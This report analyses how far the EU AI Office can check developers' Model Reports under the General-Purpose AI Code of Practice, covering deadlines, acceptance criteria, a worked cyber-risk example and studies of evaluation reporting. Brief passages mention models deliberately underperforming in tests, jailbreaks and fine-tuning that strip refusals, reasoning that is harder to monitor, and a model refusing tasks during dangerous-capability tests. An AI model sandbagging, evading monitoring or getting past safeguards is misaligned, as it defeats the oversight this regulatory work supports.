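# What the EU AI Office can verify from model reports under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

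## What is a Model Report, and who must send one to the AI Office?

A Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) is a document in which the developer of a very advanced AI model describes the model's large-scale risks and argues that they are acceptable. The developer sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such developers under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The commitment to write one comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary rulebook from July 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed. The Commission has announced that, for signatories, it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Much of Europe's oversight of the most capable models therefore depends on documents that companies write about their own products. This report examines how much of their content the AI Office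 can check.

### Which models the rules cover

The relevant chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

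Extra duties apply to a smaller group of models, those "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to belong to this group, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows that this year's amendment of the Act did not change the figure.

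A developer can estimate its total by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak it reached. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second each, running at 40% of that peak, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and pass the threshold after about 29 days.

The guidelines also specify which compute counts toward the threshold. They include compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that the developer keeps private, including discarded samples. They exclude compute used to test the model or to train a larger "parent" model from which the developer distilled the new one (distillation means training a model on another model's outputs). A distilled model could therefore be quite capable and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold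 as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the deadline can fall before training starts. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards that a company has built or plans to build as grounds for an exception.

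### What the law asks, and what the Code adds

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties. ("Provider" is the law's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company has its seat.) As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
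- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack to an adequate level.

The article contains little else. It doesn't mention a Model Report or specify how much testing is enough. The Code adds the Model Report and much of the detail. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office, led the drafting. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the four duties into ten commitments. The seventh is to write a Model Report before a model goes on the market, keep it up to date and give the AI Office access to it. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, matter little here.

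### What a signature is worth

Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning it is treated as compliant with the obligations the standard covers. Following the Code gives no such presumption, and the Code states in its first objective that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In principle, the Commission could agree that a company had followed every measure in the Code and still find that it had breached Article 55.

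The European Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, and according to its *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time. So a signatory that failed to send a Model Report would break its commitment under the Code, but it would seem to break the law only if it could not show compliance with Article 55 another way. The Court of Justice of the EU would have final authority over that interpretation.

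In practice, the Commission treats signatories and other providers differently. For signatories, it looks mainly at adherence to the Code, promises "increased trust", and may count the commitments they have implemented as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Providers outside the Code must also report their measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. The Commission warns that these providers may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them. This gives providers a fairly strong incentive to sign. It also means that the Model Report is meant to spare signatories some questions, which makes its reliability more important.

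### Who has signed

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has also committed to Model Reports but must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

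Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign the Code. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported its decision in July 2025, and Meta is still not on the list of signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the main Chinese developers, are not on it either. Article 55 still applies to any of these companies that puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market. Such a company must explain its measures to the AI Office, but it doesn't have to use a Model Report or follow the Code's timetable.

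The list of signatories does not show how many Model Reports there are. Several signatories are small firms, and the list does not mark which ones have models above 10^25 FLOP. Companies without such a model may sign the safety chapter voluntarily. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a help-desk answer, states only that "most of the relevant providers" have signed and are implementing the Code.

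### Since when

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. It promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, remembers the supervision of that period as very cooperative. The Commission's powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained shortly beforehand in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

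Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Some older models that people still use may therefore not have a complete Model Report yet, and this would not be a violation.

The 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus or Digital Omnibus has caused some confusion about these dates because it postponed the rules for "high-risk AI systems", a different category that concerns particular uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. While the amendment was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

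### The Framework and the Model Report

Signatories write two kinds of document, a Framework and Model Reports. The Framework describes how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risks across its models, who inside the company is responsible, and the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories reassess it at least every twelve months. A Model Report applies those criteria to one model and gives the evidence and reasons for going ahead with it. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.), a single report may cover several models only if the risk assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. Small and medium-sized companies may go into less detail.

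The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, the long first phase of training that builds its general abilities. Everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. A new version number therefore does not by itself require a new Model Report. The developer needs a new report if it started again with a fresh pre-training run, while further training of the old model is covered by an update to the existing report.

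### Deadlines, updates and redactions

The AI Act sets the deadline for the notification. The rest of the timetable comes from the Code.

| Occasion | What the signatory must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or the provider learns that it will | Notify the Commission | Within two weeks |
| A model is on its way to the market | Confirm the Framework and give the AI Office access | Confirm within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release; give access within five business days of confirming |
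| Release on the EU market | Give access to the Model Report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later under conditions |
| A deliberate change to a released model undermines the report's argument | Redo the risk assessment and update the report | Before the changed model becomes available; access within five business days of confirming the update |
| Other events undermine the argument | Update the report | Within "a reasonable amount of time"; access within five business days of confirming the update |
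| Six months pass | Update the report, if the model is among the company's most capable | At least every six months, with exceptions |

The table includes no approval step because neither Article 55 nor the Code's rule on submission (Measure 7.7) requires a provider to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. A signatory can submit its report on launch day and still be on time, in which case the AI Office starts reading the report when the public starts using the model.

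A signatory may delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. It must also cover any material changes that the model brings to the wider risk landscape. It need not contain the evaluation results or the sample outputs, so until the full report arrives, the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

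A signatory must provide an update when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument. Samwald and colleagues give examples: the model has gained new tools or abilities, people use it in materially different ways, a serious incident or near miss has occurred, or better test methods suggest that the old assessment was wrong. The signatory makes that judgement itself. It also has some control over the five-day deadline for handing over an update, because the five days start when the update is "confirmed", meaning approved under the company's own procedures.

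The six-month rule is firmer because it applies without a trigger, but it has three exceptions. A signatory can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it on the market in less than a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every systemic risk. The second exception may apply often because companies now release models so frequently.

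The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office the whole report, redacting only what national security law requires them to. They may not redact passages to protect commercial secrets, but Article 78 of the AI Act binds the authorities to confidentiality. The national security exception covers any such law to which the signatory is subject, including the laws of countries outside the EU, so an American company could presumably withhold a passage if American law required it to.

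### What the public gets to see

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but signatories remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

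A company could publish more, and the Code mentions a public link as one way of giving the AI Office access to the report. But nothing obliges a company to do so, and companies tend to publish other kinds of documents. For example, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such an outline is a company's public description of its own practice, and readers cannot tell from it what the AI Office received about any particular model.

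Anyone outside the AI Office and the companies therefore has to work from indirect evidence. The Code's text is public, so outsiders can see what a Model Report should contain. Developers also publish safety documents when they release models, which give some idea of how they argue and how much data they show. Only the companies and the AI Office know whether the confidential reports are better or worse than these public documents.

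## What must the report say to justify that the risk is acceptable?

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it releases a model. In the Model Report, the signatory documents that assessment and defends its conclusion.

### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory starts by identifying the systemic risks that its model could pose. Samwald and colleagues list four that every signatory must assess:

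- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning that the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning that the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning that the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

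The signatory must also look for other risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, and it decides for itself which ones do.

For each risk, the signatory then develops scenarios that describe how the harm might happen. A cyber scenario might involve a small criminal group that uses the model to break into hospital networks. The signatory chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the result is "appropriate".

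The signatory then analyses the risk. It gathers background information, for example from incident databases and expert interviews, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that it can reveal abilities nobody thought to look for. The signatory also builds a risk model, which traces the path from the AI model's abilities to the harm in the scenario. It estimates how probable and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a range of damage in euros, but under the Code it can also be a single word such as "moderate".

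The signatory compares the result with its acceptance criteria, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add mitigations and repeat the process from the start. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or restrict access to vetted users. These safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaking (writing prompts to get around a model's refusals) and fine-tuning that removes those refusals. The more the conclusion depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the signatory has to test it.

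Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable. Its options include restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

### What each part of the report contains

Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe the model's architecture, training, abilities and tendencies in broad terms, along with the tools and access it has. The report must also list the available versions and explain how people use the model or are likely to use it. The signatory must include the principles the model is supposed to follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything).

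Measure 7.2 contains the acceptance justification, which the next part of this section covers.

Measure 7.3 requires most of the evidence. The signatory must explain how it identified the risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and what its risk modelling and estimates showed. It must provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with a few sample outputs and a description of the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with human performance. The report must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability, which shows how much of the claimed safety comes from the safeguards.

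The same measure requires the report to describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, the company's security against theft of the model, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. Under the Code, every signatory must protect at least against outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million.

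Measure 7.4 also requires the model report to include any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers. A signatory that used no external evaluator must explain why it qualified for an exception.

Measure 7.5 concerns changes in the wider risk landscape. The Code's examples include a new architecture that makes capable models much cheaper to train, and a model whose chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, has become harder for humans to read. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes a similar change that has already happened. OpenAI's public system card for GPT-6 Astra described monitoring of the model's reasoning as harder and less reliable than before. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. A Model Report on Astra would presumably have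 to cover the same change.

A signatory can skip the external evaluation if it treats a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, though it must still justify the comparison in the report. It may do this if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks (apart from minor increases that don't matter for the risk), and it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, so the comparison could rest on a model that never went through the Code's full assessment.

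### The acceptance justification

Measure 7.2 is only three points long, but it contains the conclusion that everything else in the report supports.

The signatory must first give a "detailed justification" for its view that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and explain the safety margins it has used. The Code does not define "detailed". It does specify what the margins must take into account:

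- The source of the risk may change. A model can become more capable after the assessment, for instance when someone connects it to better tools.
- The assessment may be wrong. Testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, and the signatory should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- The safeguards may fail because someone circumvents or disables them.

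The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but it need not be a number. A signatory could set its limit at 20% and act at 15%, or it could adopt a rule for what to do when it is uncertain. For example, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's Framework, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI also treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Both rules are cautious, but a reader cannot tell from them how large the margin is, partly because whether a company can "rule out" a capability depends on how much doubt it tolerates.

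Second, the report must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This may be the most useful requirement in Measure 7.2 for a regulator, because a well-written condition is a prediction that someone can check later. One checkable condition would be "if public tools raise the model's success rate on our cyber tasks above 15%". It would add almost nothing to write "if the model's capabilities change materially", since the Code already lists that as a reason to update the report. The Code does not require the conditions to be observable from outside the company or to include a threshold.

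Third, the signatory describes how it decided to proceed, including whether outside parties such as governments had a say and whether and how external evaluators influenced the decision. It does not have to record disagreement among its own staff. A report could therefore comply with the measure without mentioning that the head of the testing team had advised against release.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

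The Code does not define acceptable risk. Its glossary defines "acceptance criteria" as the criteria signatories use to decide whether their risks are acceptable, and signatories write those criteria themselves in their Frameworks.

For the four compulsory risks, a signatory's criteria must include tiers, which are levels defined at least partly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. In its Framework, the signatory must outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will reach the next one. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In every case, it must justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

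A company whose model reaches a risk tier may still be able to release it after adding the safeguards its Framework calls for.

The Code leaves open the most important choices: where a tier begins, how much harm is tolerable and how probable that harm may be. By contrast, its security rules specify a minimum attacker and that attacker's budget. The Code's general standards don't settle these choices. Signatories must keep their Frameworks "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice is what providers of these models accept among themselves as working best, so the standard depends partly on the industry it applies to.

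Two public documents fill the gap in very different ways. One is the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In the August version, a model reaches a cyber tier when, with proper elicitation, it can solve with 50% reliability offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to verify the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber abilities. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

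OpenAI describes its three cyber tiers in words. A model reaches the second, for example, if it substantially helps small organisations by removing bottlenecks that now keep them from scaling up cyber operations. OpenAI says it has set in advance the test scores that would suggest a model has reached a tier, but the public document does not include them. The final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This may well be sensible, since no single test captures a risk of this kind, but it means that an outsider could not work out the decision even with all the scores.

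The same document has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. Yet manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code requires measurable tiers. The full Framework, which OpenAI must send to the AI Office without redactions, may contain tiers for manipulation. If it doesn't, the AI Office would have good grounds to object.

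The document also defines the risks it covers partly by size, including those where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. These figures do not come from the Code. Readers can see from them which harms OpenAI considers, but not what probability of such a harm it would accept.

The main argument for letting companies write their own criteria is that nobody yet knows how to write good ones for everybody. The Code's recitals describe finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge", and a fixed list of tests could be obsolete within a year. Companies also know their models best and can adapt a limit when a new kind of risk appears. OpenAI argues in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), its July statement about its compliance, that rules must stay flexible as the technology advances. OpenAI has an obvious interest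 in that conclusion, but Martino Lena, who is critical of the present arrangement, also thinks that expecting regulators to set fixed safety standards is too optimistic and that such standards may be the wrong goal.

The company that sets the limit has a conflict of interest, because it earns money if its model stays below that limit. The rules for changing a Framework do little to reduce the temptation to loosen it. A signatory may revise its criteria after a disappointing test result if it records how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version. The changelog at least makes a self-serving revision visible.

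The AI Office also cannot easily tell whether one company's standard for "acceptable" risk is stricter than another's, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. GovAI recommends that companies use a standard format to report how much a model helps with biological tasks, and that they tie each capability threshold to a named response.

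Martino Lena adds that the Code requires companies to justify their criteria but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. In her view, many value judgements pass as technical ones. One of her examples is again GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused tasks in tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks had it not refused. She considers this cautious choice defensible, but it is still a judgement about whether overstating an ability is worse than missing it. Another company could choose the opposite without having to present that as a judgement. She would like the AI Office to keep a public list of where such choices arise, so that companies have to explain each one.

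Some Frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to consider going further than it otherwise would because a rival has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July that such clauses should apply only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Office evidently did not rule them out, which is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.2. That measure allows signatories to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, so the clauses seem to conflict with it unless a risk can become acceptable because another company has already created it.

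Letting companies choose their tests seems reasonable while the science is this young, but letting them decide how much harm is tolerable is harder to defend. Developers have no special expertise in how much risk the public should bear, and the Code could have set an upper limit on that risk without prescribing any tests.

The AI Office could still narrow the discretion by issuing guidance, because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with it. The Commission has begun to publish detailed interpretations of individual commitments. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released on 28 October, analyses Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It examines the wording, context and purpose of the rules and turns the rules into priorities and a checklist. No equivalent study of Commitment 4, on acceptance,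 or Commitment 7, on Model Reports, appears to be public yet.

Signatories' own accounts don't fill the gap. OpenAI's statement of July 2026 names the documents that guide its decisions but does not explain why the risks of any particular model are acceptable. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is more specific and mostly follows the Code, but is slightly looser in places. For example, the Code excuses a company from a six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools "have not changed", while OpenAI's framework does so if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed".

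### An invented example

This invented case follows the form of a typical argument. Under its Framework's limit for cyber offence, a provider will not release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's success rate on a set of expert-level cyber tasks reaches 20%. Its new model succeeds in 24 of 200 runs, or 12%, so the provider concludes that the cyber risk is acceptable.

That conclusion needs at least seven premises.

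1. The provider counted correctly. Someone, or some program, had to decide what a success was. Suppose that the model refused to cooperate in 12 of the 176 failed runs. If the provider counts refusals as successes, as OpenAI did with Astra, the rate rises to 36 of 200, or 18%. If it leaves those runs out, the rate is about 13%.

2. The sample is large enough. With 200 independent runs, a result of 12% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 17% (a 95% confidence interval), which is still below the limit. But the runs may not be independent. If they were ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the model tended to solve a task either every time or never, the test would be worth little more than 20 observations. The upper end of the interval would then lie above 20%.

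3. The provider drew out the model's full ability. The Code requires testers to match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the scenario, and to minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. If a skilled criminal group can build better tools around the model than the testers did, 12% is too low.

4. The tasks resemble the attacks that matter. A test environment may lack the defenders, the monitoring and the messy old software of a real network, so the model could do worse in reality, or better. The measure of success has to fit as well. An attacker who can try ten times cares about the chance of succeeding at least once. If every attempt at every task had an independent 12% chance, that would come to about 72%. If instead the model always solved 12% of the tasks and never the others, repetition would not help at all.

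5. A success rate below 20% means an acceptable level of harm. This premise connects the test to the world, and the test itself provides no evidence for it. The provider needs its risk model here: how many people would try such attacks, how often they would succeed against real defences, how much damage they would do, and how much of this would happen without the model.

6. The gap between 12% and 20% is a sufficient safety margin. Eight percentage points may look comfortable, but the model's success rate only has to grow by two thirds to close the gap. Better tools or further training might do that before the next update of the report. The margin also has to absorb the errors in the other premises, and several of them could push the rate in the same direction.

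7. Nothing outside this test changes the verdict. The model might fail at attacking on its own but be a superb assistant to a human hacker, which is a different scenario and needs a different test. The Code also requires the provider to find the overall systemic risk acceptable, so a good result for cyber offence cannot make up for a bad one elsewhere.

The provider does not need to make a claim about safeguards here, because it argues that even the model's full ability is below the limit. The provider could still release a model that scored 25% if its Framework allowed this with stronger safeguards, but the justification would then depend on how well those safeguards resist attack.

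The report must contain material on nearly all of these points. Measure 7.3 covers the scoring, the elicitation and the risk model, Measure 7.2 covers the margin, and the Framework justifies the limit. The AI Office can check some of these premises more easily than others. It can quickly redo the arithmetic, but test data cannot show that 20% was the right limit.

### How close this comes to a safety case

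A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. The Code's chapter never uses the term, but a Model Report has many of the same elements. It describes the context in which people will use the model, concludes that the risks are acceptable, and presents evidence for that conclusion. A good safety case also includes the conditions under which the justification would fail.

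A safety case differs from the justification the Code requires mostly in structure. In a safety case, the author breaks the main claim into smaller claims and connects each to its evidence, so that a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim, and what would follow if that evidence were wrong. The Code requires the same kinds of content but not these connections. A signatory has to explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how the model will be used, but it need not list every premise of its argument, identify the weakest one, or answer the best objections to its conclusion.

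A provider can still organise its report as a safety case, which would make the AI Office's work much easier. But the provider in the invented example could also comply by reporting 24 successes in 200 runs in one chapter, explaining its margin in another and pointing to its Framework for the limit. The AI Office would then have to work out the seven premises itself.

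## Which claims can be tested by reading the report alone?

Once the AI Office has worked out the premises behind an acceptance justification, it can sort them by how it would test them. It can test some using only the report, the signatory's Framework and arithmetic. It can compare others with evidence from outside the company, such as public benchmarks or known incidents. For many of the premises, though, a reader must rely on the provider's word.

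The table sorts some claims that the provider in the invented cyber example might make.

| The provider's claim | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model succeeded in 24 of 200 runs, or 12% | Redo the arithmetic and work out the statistical uncertainty |
| Our Framework sets the limit at 20% | Look it up in the Framework |
| The model is worse at hacking than models already on the market | Compare it with public benchmarks and other companies' reports |
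| Nobody has used our previous model in a serious attack | Look for incidents, which could refute the claim but hardly prove it |
| We have reported every relevant cyber test | Take the provider's word, unless there is an obvious gap |
| Our testers were as skilled as the criminals in the scenario | Take the provider's word, after judging how plausible the details are |
| Our filters stop nearly all harmful requests in daily use | Take the provider's word |

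### Checks on paper

The simplest check is whether the report contains everything the Code requires, and software can do much of this checking. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a system that uses several language models to score how complete a developer's public documentation is. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Inconsistent section names made the information harder to find. Across the documents for five leading models and 100 shorter model descriptions, the researchers counted 947 different section names, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them. The AI Office may have similar trouble, because the Code lists what a Model Report must contain but doesn't set headings or an order.

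Some gaps in testing are easy to spot by reading a report. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared companies' reported tests in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It noted that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered biological risks but not chemical ones. Every signatory must assess chemical risk, so the AI Office would have an obvious reason to ask about a similar gap in a Model Report.

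The AI Office can also check whether the report applies the limits in the company's Framework. This works well when a limit is a number, such as 20%. But if the Framework defines its tiers in words, as OpenAI's public version does for cyber risks, two careful readers could disagree about whether a model has reached one.

Comparing a report with earlier ones can be just as revealing. The AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. The company wrote in its Claude Sonnet 3.7 report that the model did so well on one set of biology tests that the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. In its next report, on Claude 4, it didn't repeat this and simply stated that the models were below the threshold. The Code requires a changelog when a company updates a Model Report, but not when it writes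 a new report for a new model, so the AI Office would have to find a change like this by itself.

Some claims can be tested when the next report arrives, including a signatory's forecast of when its models will reach the next risk tier. If a company expected its models to reach a tier in 2028 and they reached it in 2026, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for a wider safety margin.

A reader can also check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman did this for reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found that the companies mostly didn't explain why their results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI placed its o3 model just below its high-risk threshold for biology, even though the model had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI didn't explain what results would have changed its conclusion.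 It also concluded that its models did not do well enough at professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but didn't specify what score would have been high enough. One of the models, Deep Research, had solved 70% of those challenges.

These reports are old for this field, and a badly explained conclusion may still be correct. But Stein-Perlman found the missing steps using only public documents, and the AI Office could check a Model Report the same way.

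### The arithmetic of the cyber example

The provider reports 24 successes in 200 runs, a success rate of p = 0.12. If the runs are independent, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or about 0.023. The 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 7.5% to 16.5%. Wilson's formula, which is a little more accurate, gives about 8% to 17%. Both intervals lie below the 20% limit, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the pass.

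The reader can then change the assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds. If the provider counted the model's 12 refusals as successes, the success rate would be 18%, with an interval from 12.7% to 23.3%, and the provider could no longer rule out a true rate above its limit. If the 200 runs were ten nearly identical attempts at each of 20 tasks, the upper end of the interval around the original 12% would rise to about 26%.

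Both calculations take a minute, but they require the number of refusals, the number of separate tasks and the number of attempts at each task, which the provider may not have reported.

### Which details does a reader need?

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting such details, with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria and applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, though its authors think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber risks. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partially satisfies. Among other things, the developer should state:

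- how many tasks and runs the test included, and how uncertain the result is;
- which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active and how far refusals affected the result;
- what prompts, tools and computing budget the model had;
- how human experts performed, how many took part and under what conditions;
- which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the company chose them before the test;
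- what evidence would have changed the overall conclusion;
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release.

The Code covers a lot of this in Measure 7.3. But it does not mention refusals, the number of runs or statistical uncertainty by name, or require signatories to state whether they chose their thresholds in advance. A signatory that left all of these out might still argue that it had described its evaluations properly.

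The Code requires more examples than STREAM, which calls for one sample question and answer per test. A Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But if 12 of the 200 runs ended in refusals, five random samples would include at least one of them only about 27% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the next section covers what it could learn from them.

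### How published reports score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, then applied it to three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently before all three settled any disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

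OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic satisfied at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partially satisfied in at least one of the three reports, eight of them fully. No report satisfied the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and specifying what would have falsified the conclusion.

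The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, the sample is tiny, and Reed and colleagues believe reporting has become more detailed over time. Still, the missing items are important for an acceptance justification. The item on falsification is close to the Code's existing requirement to state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A signatory that takes this requirement seriously would have to give the AI Office more than any of these companies gave the public.

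*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in a broader survey. It scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers on nine features, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), but poorly on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). The scores measure only how thorough the reporting was, so a report that admitted nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, could get full marks for its coverage of review.

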